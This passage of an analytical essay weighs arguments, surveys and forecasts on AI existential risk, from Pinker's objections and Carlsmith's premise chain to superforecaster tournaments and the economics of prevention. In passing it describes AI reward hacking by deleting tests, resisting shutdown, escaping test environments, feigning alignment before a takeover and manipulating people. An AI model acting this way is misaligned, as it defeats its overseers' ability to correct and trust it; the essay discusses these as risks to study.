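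Pinker replied that speed helps little in searching for theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose the number doubles with every symbol added to a theory. A machine that searches a thousand times faster can then examine theories only about ten symbols longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson objected that Pinker had changed the example, in which the imaginary AI has Einstein's talent for skipping nearly all the wrong theories as well as the extra speed.

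Pinker's other reply is stronger. Particle accelerators and clinical trials take time to produce data, however fast scientists think, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". This limit would slow an AI that had to develop a new weapon in a laboratory, but it would hardly slow one breaking into computers, which would learn within seconds whether each attempt had worked.

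### Pinker's forecasts

Alexander accuses Pinker of doubting at every stage since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were collecting GPT-3's blunders. The model could not reliably say, for example, how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would avoid such mistakes. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" in the essay Aaronson published.

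Alexander was right. GPT-4 could do the sums, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem in the mathematics of fluids. Pinker had also observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people were soon using it for all three.

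But Alexander makes the 2022 forecast sound firmer than it was. Pinker expressed a doubt, and admitted in the same essay that neural networks had already refuted his intuitions about what they could do. Alexander also quotes Pinker's 2023 remark, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", which allows for steady improvement. That remark was still wrong by at least one measure, since METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI models could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

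Pinker's forecast about driving did better. In July 2022 he told Aaronson that AI appeared to be "years if not decades away" from surpassing human drivers, and it took years, though not decades. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the driverless-taxi company Waymo had analysed more than 270 million miles of driving and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

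This record is a reason to discount Pinker's judgement about what AI will be unable to do. His theory of intelligence led him to expect that larger models would keep making silly mistakes, and they largely stopped making the ones he had in mind. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is improbable because AI will never become capable enough should be less confident. But a machine that can prove theorems may have no motive to harm anyone and no means of doing it. So Alexander's better forecasts about capability do not show that his odds of extinction are right, since those odds also depend on the goals AI systems will have and whether people can control those systems.

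The strength of the argument also depends on the period considered. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, responded to Coxon's warning by telling readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030, but someone could agree with that and still be very unsure about 2070. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and thinks AI is already doing harm, but he believes that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

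### Where dangerous goals would come from

Pinker also doubts that an intelligent machine would want to take over. In the 2022 essay he wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so someone has to build it into the system. Natural selection gave humans a desire for power and status, but a translation program did not evolve that way, and he thinks people who expect it to develop an "alpha-male lust for domination" are extrapolating from themselves. He also scorns scenarios in which an AI told to cure cancer does so by monstrous means, or one told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that such a machine would have to be brilliant enough to outwit humanity, yet too stupid to understand what its owners had meant.

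According to Robbins, Alexander answers that a machine can have goals that go beyond what its builders intended. This is plausible because developers train a language model by rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest, rather than by writing a goal into it. Training adjusts the model's weights until it scores well. The model may end up pursuing something that was only correlated with high scores during training, as when a coding system deletes the tests it was supposed to pass.

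Such a system may be intelligent enough to understand exactly what the programmer wanted and still do something else, because understanding a wish does not by itself create a motive to fulfil it. Pinker should find this easy to accept, since he holds that goals and intelligence are separate.

A takeover would not require a lust for domination either. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with money, computing power and freedom from being switched off. An AI that cared only about curing cancer would therefore have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it. The evidence on how strongly real models act on such reasons is mixed. Ng tried and failed to make GPT-4 start a nuclear war to cut carbon emissions, which supports Pinker. The models that broke out of their testing environments in 2026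 show that AI systems sometimes cross boundaries their makers have set, but they don't show that AI systems want power.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue along Pinker's lines. In January 2025 he told Yudkowsky that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) places his old arguments in the bottom layer of the debate, among the thoughts people have when they first consider the subject. These arguments have well-known rejoinders, and he thinks sceptics need to answer those instead of repeating the arguments. He is still far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk. The existence of a rejoinder also does not settle the matter, since a well-known rejoinder can be wrong.

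Pinker also expects ordinary safety work to deal with AI's dangers. In 2022 he listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception, and predicted that each would need its own mixture of policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. Robbins includes legal liability among the safeguards he now proposes. The same kind of work made aeroplanes much safer, as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their designs. The method relies on someone surviving to learn from the accident. It would work for AI if small failures came first and resembled the large ones closely enough for people to learn from them.

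### What a rogue AI would have to do

In their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the computer scientists Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that people would get plenty of warning. They were responding to the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton, Bengio and others had signed. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and ask how it could physically kill everyone. They write that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting or over-consumption, or changing the environment. They conclude that current AI cannot do any of these.

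| Route to extinction | What a rogue AI would need | Where people could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for resources | An economy that runs without people, from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories | At each major step towards full automation |
| Hunting | Control of weapons of mass destruction | When governments start to build autonomous weapons of this kind |
| Changing the environment | A huge expansion of data centres and energy use | When people decide whether to build them |

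Richards and colleagues call these opportunities checkpoints. Until an economy can run itself, they argue, an AI that killed humanity would cut off its own supply of electricity and chips, so it would have as much reason to protect people as people have to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. They also expect automation of the physical economy to be slow, because robots, unlike software, cannot be copied almost instantly. According to Robbins, Pinker also sees AI's dependence on human-built chips and power as insurance against an apocalypse.

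This argument is useful because anyone can check it. No country in 2026 has an economy that would keep running if its people died. But the argument assumes that the AI would try to survive. A system carrying out a terrorist's instructions, or pursuing a goal it could complete before the power failed, might release a virus even if the data centres would then shut down.

The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also examines the argument from checkpoints. A checkpoint protects people only if they recognise it in time and are willing to stop there. Full automation would arrive as thousands of profitable improvements to mines, ports and factories, and no single one would obviously be the step that made humans dispensable. A government that stopped at one of them would also see its rivals carry on. Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand over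 the power themselves.

Alexander helped write a scenario in which they do. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has two endings, and Pinker opens his rejoinder with the worse one. A superintelligent AI waits until alignment appears to be solved. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Pinker points out that 2027, the forecast's most likely year, was only six weeks away when he wrote. But the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for very capable AI to arrive, so a peaceful 2027 would not refute an ending set in 2030.

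The story is far too detailed to be likely as told, but it does expose a weakness in the argument from dependence. An AI that needs people has a reason to behave well for as long as it needs them, whether or not it is aligned. Its good behaviour during that time would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards.

The events of 2026 partly test whether people respond to warnings. After the summer's escapes, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training, as Richards and colleagues would expect. But both released stronger models within months. If Anthropic's monitoring is as weak as METR's reviewers suspected, the company may also miss the next warning.

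An AI might also persuade or trick people into doing its physical work. Richards and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest teaching people about AI and building software that detects manipulation, much as organisations defend against phishing. Such measures help, but phishing still works on some people, and a rogue AI would not need to fool everyone.

Their evidence from biology is less reassuring than they intend. To show that intelligence does not drive extinctions, they cite the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and is thought to have helped kill three-quarters of all species. But if organisms without goals can cause a mass extinction as a side effect of growing, an AI would not need hostile intentions to cause one. The dependence argument is also weaker against takeover than against extinction. An AI that needed workers for its power stations might keep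 people alive and under its control, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to stop. They deny only that it should be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They ask why researchers who believe in the risk don't call for an end to all AI research, or for the bombing of data centres. Most researchers would not want that, so Richards and colleagues infer that at some level they think extinction very unlikely. But someone could put the risk at 10% and oppose bombing because it might start a war. Their comparison with asteroids is better. Societies spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike because one is improbable, but they know it is improbable because governments paid astronomers to look.

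### Long chains of assumptions

All these stories of catastrophe need several things to happen, which Pinker regards as a general fault. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people worried about AI build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The blog's view was similar.

His mathematics is right up to a point. If an outcome requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps it falls to about 11%. Each condition added to a story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, even though the extra detail may make the story feel more convincing.

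Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for AI in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He estimated the probability that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true.

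| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
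| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT. The first two premises look much more likely to be true in 2026 than they did in 2021. Treating them as certain and keeping his other numbers gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

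The six premises are still a good way to find out where people disagree. Pinker's view of intelligence does little to weaken the first, which does not mention general intelligence or omniscience. His doubts about goals bear on the third. Richards and colleagues' checkpoints bear mostly on the fifth, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep AI under control. A critic can think the conclusion improbable without disputing every premise. One who accepted Carlsmith's other figures but put the third and fifth premises at 5% each would get a probability of about 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

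### How multiplying can mislead

Yudkowsky calls a common mistake in such calculations the "multiple-stage fallacy". A writer divides an event into many stages, gives each a modest probability and multiplies these to get a tiny one. His example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination the following year.

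But the stages were correlated. Whatever got Trump through the first few also made him more likely to get through the rest. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, a candidate has a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages, and in the other the chance is 10%. Before the race starts, the chance of surviving any particular stage is 50%, so a forecaster who multiplies the six chances together gets 1.6%. The true chance of surviving all six is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, which is 27%.

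Carlsmith avoided the crude form of this mistake by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. But that is hard to do well. To estimate his fifth premise, a reader in 2021 had to imagine a world where companies had already deployed AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world are probably worse at controlling AI than we would hope, which should raise the chance of losing control altogether. But a disaster on that scale might frighten governments into acting, which should lower that chance. The correlation can run either way, so a critic cannot assume that Carlsmith's figure was too low.

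He also left out other routes to catastrophe. His chain covers only AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes before 2070, which excludes, for example, a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to design a virus. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%. Gowers discusses an attempt by the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman to classify the ways AI might kill everyone, with example scenarios for each class. Refuting one scenario, such as the paperclip maximiser, does not refute the others.

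How someone divides up the problem also affects which outcome looks improbable. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his view, researchers must solve alignment in time, companies must use the solution, and everyone else must refrain from building a dangerous system without it. If there were six such conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, multiplying them would give humanity a 26% chance of survival. That figure is as doubtful as Silver's 2%, because a world competent enough to meet the first condition is more likely to meet the others.

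## Whether the probability can be estimated

Carlsmith got about 5% by multiplying six guesses, and someone with different guesses could get almost any figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore such numbers, though they don't object to academics or companies making forecasts. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's percentage is not such a reason. Their example is a restriction on releasing open-weight models, which would deprive people of something now because of a danger that may never arise.

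### No cases to count, no theory and no track record

A forecaster can try to justify a probability by counting similar past events. Car insurers do this with the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that figure would describe today's systems, not the future ones that worry people.

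Forecasters can also estimate a probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, even though it has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own record. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, their election record would be no reason to believe them. They also argue that ordinary scoring can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never reports less than 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about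 a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The second forecaster is wrong only about the rarest events, and only slightly, so luck on all the other events hides the difference.

This calculation compares total scores on two different sets of events. A judge who looked only at the rare events would need far fewer events. If a forecaster were right to give a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events, about five should happen, and the chance that none did would be less than 1%. So people can detect exaggerated probabilities, at least for events that are common enough to collect. But a good record on 500 bank failures and volcanic eruptions would still be weak evidence of skill at predicting what a superintelligence will do.

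Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Pinker's complaint about dubious assumptions leads to much the same view, since multiplying subjective estimates together does not produce a measurement. People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

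Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and within the AI safety community a high figure can signal commitment. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Ignoring those reasons is not a good way to find out how large the risk is. Their rule about the burden of proof may be a good one for legislators, though for medicines governments put the burden on companies, which must show that a product is safe before selling it.

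### What ignorance implies

A government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would prevent a possible AI disaster costing $10 trillion. Judged by expected cost, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance were lower, even if she has never estimated it.

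Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict AI development. They oppose restrictions, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented below their essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk is high.

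Wide uncertainty doesn't make the probability low. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the overall chance is about 5%, because the higher figure dominates the average. A very low estimate is also sensitive to mistakes in its reasoning. Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or 500 times the model's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom making this point about errors in first estimates. They reply that no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong, so the correction is also a guess.

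Uncertainty alone cannot justify a substantial probability, since the same reasoning would require us all to worry about alien landings. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A sceptic replied that the chance for any given decade starts far below 1%, and that progress in language models is not evidence of progress towards general AI. The sceptic's demand for evidence is fair, but the claim about language models is hard to maintain now that they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

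Numbers also make it easier to hold people to account. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities let others track who has been right about AI progress. Verbal estimates are harder to check because readers can interpret them differently. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which one reader might take as 1% and another as 30%.

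Officials can deal with uncertainty about AI risk without relying on a single percentage. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but describes alternatives to asking for a probability.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

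Grace and co-authors ran another survey in 2024, with 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Most were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the theory that the alarm is a way to sell products.

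Researchers may have become only slightly more worried between the two surveys. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the share giving at least 10% in 2023 was already between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question. Alexander guesses that the figure would probably be higher now, which is plausible after the events of 2026.

Researchers also give different answers when the wording changes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys, Grace reports that of the four questions on extinction-like outcomes in 2023, three had a median answer of 5% and one had a median of 10%. She takes this as a sign that the finding is robust, and it is in the sense that no wording made the typical answer negligible. But in the 2022 survey, the median was 10% for extinction or disempowerment because humans failed to control AI, and only 5% for AI causing it in any way. The first outcome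 is a case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap, but respondents were clearly not basing their answers on a stable estimate.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive vary even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about AI that could do most professions or about the full automation of labour. On Metaculus, forecasters once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams.

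Some estimates differ because they use different thresholds for a disaster. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business carried on as usual. But their examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which humanity would easily survive.

### Who answers

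Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team approached in 2023 took part. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that people who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported criticism that the results were too alarming. Grace's team tried to limit non-response bias and tested for it. Such tests can compare respondents with non-respondents on things like seniority and country, but they can't show what non-respondents think about extinction.

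Non-response could have a large effect on the average. If the 15% who replied gave an average of 16% and everyone else would have said 1%, the true average would be about 3%. But nobody knows what the others would have said, and some may have ignored the email because they were busy.

An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk shows how much self-selection can skew estimates. Their mean answer to the same question, asked before the event began, was 50.5%. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend such an event are also unlikely to be typical.

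RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* let researchers name any worry. Only 3% said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This result is compatible with Grace's surveys, despite appearing to contradict them, because researchers, like the voters in *The Argument*'s poll, can take extinction seriously without putting it first.

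Researchers have also asked AI systems Grace's question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, including writing about AI risk, so their answers do not independently confirm what people think.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time to think in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts on various threats to humanity went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

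| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | 2.13% | 12% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people | 9% | 20% |

The totals come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts were more pessimistic about everything, but the gap was widest for AI extinction, and their median there was about eight times higher. Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave extinction a chance of 12% or more, and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds after months of argument. The question was about extinction, so a world in which people survived under AI control would not have counted.

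Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose, because trained forecasters have done better than specialists in other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the tournament's superforecasters and experts on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

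Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* adds that superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk if they based it on an expectation of slow progress, but not if they based it on confidence that people would control powerful AI.

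### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

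The participants looked for questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change their minds. One was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they expected even one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. People who disagree this much about the century apparently expect mostly the same things this decade, so evidence from before 2030 may not settle the argument.

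The two groups were much closer on the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm. Severe harm included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, the sceptics evidently thought AI could be dangerous but doubted that it would cause a catastrophe by 2100. They also differed from the concerned group in their general view of how the world changes.

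The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now asks specialists, superforecasters and members of the public for new predictions every month. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which fits his view that forecasting AI's progress and economic effects is useful even if forecasting extinction is not. Even on these topics, the way a question is framed can lead to errors. The summary in *Introducing LEAP* misreported experts' views on rapid progress for this reason, and the institute issued a correction after a reader noticed.

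Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel of experts and superforecasters gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

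The superforecasters had changed their minds more than the experts since the summer of 2025. They now expected AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040, and most often compared it to a technology of the century, such as electricity. They were also more optimistic, with 69.8% expecting AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. So someone can expect powerful AI fairly soon and still think it will probably go well. The panel answered before the escapes of the summer, which may have changed some of their views.

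### Estimates by individuals

Well-known people in AI often give much higher figures than the median researcher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei and Bengio. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives one from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Alexander quotes Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now warns about AI.

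| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction, no date given |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Scott Alexander | 20–33% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Doom shortly after AI reaches human level |
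| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI killing everyone |

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Williams assumes that nobody regulates or slows AI. If he thought there was an even chance of that assumption holding, and put the risk at 10% otherwise, his overall estimate would be 40%. Christiano's figure depends on AI first reaching human level. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that it is unclear what "doing nothing" about AI would mean, because AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that do what they ask. With an asteroid, we can ask what would happen if we did nothing, because its path doesn't depend on us until we try to deflect it.

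These experts are also not a random sample. Newspapers have more reason to quote someone who expects extinction than someone who doesn't, and LeCun, who says he is not worried, gives no percentage to include. The figures still show that people with detailed knowledge of AI take the danger seriously, but averaging them would be a mistake.

### The probabilities left open

The lowest group estimate for this century came from the sceptics, who in 2023 put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction alone, and a quarter of them went much lower. AI researchers typically give 5% to 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and concerned specialists say 20% or more. None of these groups has shown that its method works for this question. A reader could reasonably settle on anything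 from about 0.1% to several tens of percent. Both near-certainty of doom and a figure like one in a million would need much better evidence than anyone has.

The risk could fairly be called improbable at the bottom of this range, but few people would call a 1 in 10 chance of dying remote. It is also harder to call the risk far off than it was when Ng spoke of centuries, because the panel's median dates for AGI fall within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the danger is too speculative for anyone to defend an estimate of 3% against one of 6%, but their argument doesn't justify treating the probability as zero either.

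## How much a small chance of catastrophe should count

If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is one in a thousand, which is near the low end of the range that surveys and forecasts suggest, the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen. Whether preventing it still deserves priority depends on how much is at stake and how much spending could reduce the risk.

### Counting only people alive now

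The most modest argument for prioritising AI risk rests only on the lives of people alive today. Suppose a programme in a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. The programme saves an expected 340,000 lives (0.001 × 340 million). At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies use, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per resident.

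The $10 million figure comes mostly from studies of wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, 10,000 of them receive $10 million for one expected death. Agencies use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

The argument holds only if a programme actually lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the total risk is one in a thousand, the programme would have to eliminate it.

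Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give a more detailed version for the United States. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the three into a risk of at least 17% over the next hundred years. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

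Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they assume these would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that killed at least 5 billion would kill at least five-ninths of them. On these figures, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then suppose the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this goes to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

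The 0.1 is the weak point because it is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and say that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so we can infer little about AI alone from the total. On their cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

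### How much of national income

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

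His model makes that allowance. The baseline assumes a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing, which is also true of the baseline if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

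Spending 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Over ten years it costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to measure the value of a life in years of income but the spending in ten-year periods, which makes lives look ten times too valuable. With both in years, the baseline would justify no spending unless the risk were above about 2.5% or the money worked better than Jones assumed. The simpler calculation, $100,000 a person to remove a 1% risk, does not have this problem.

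*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also reaches a large figure, finding that even at a 1% risk, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe. But that calculation assumes the sacrifice would remove the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. The 1% must therefore be the chance of actual harm, which may be lower than the chance of misalignment.

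### Malaria nets

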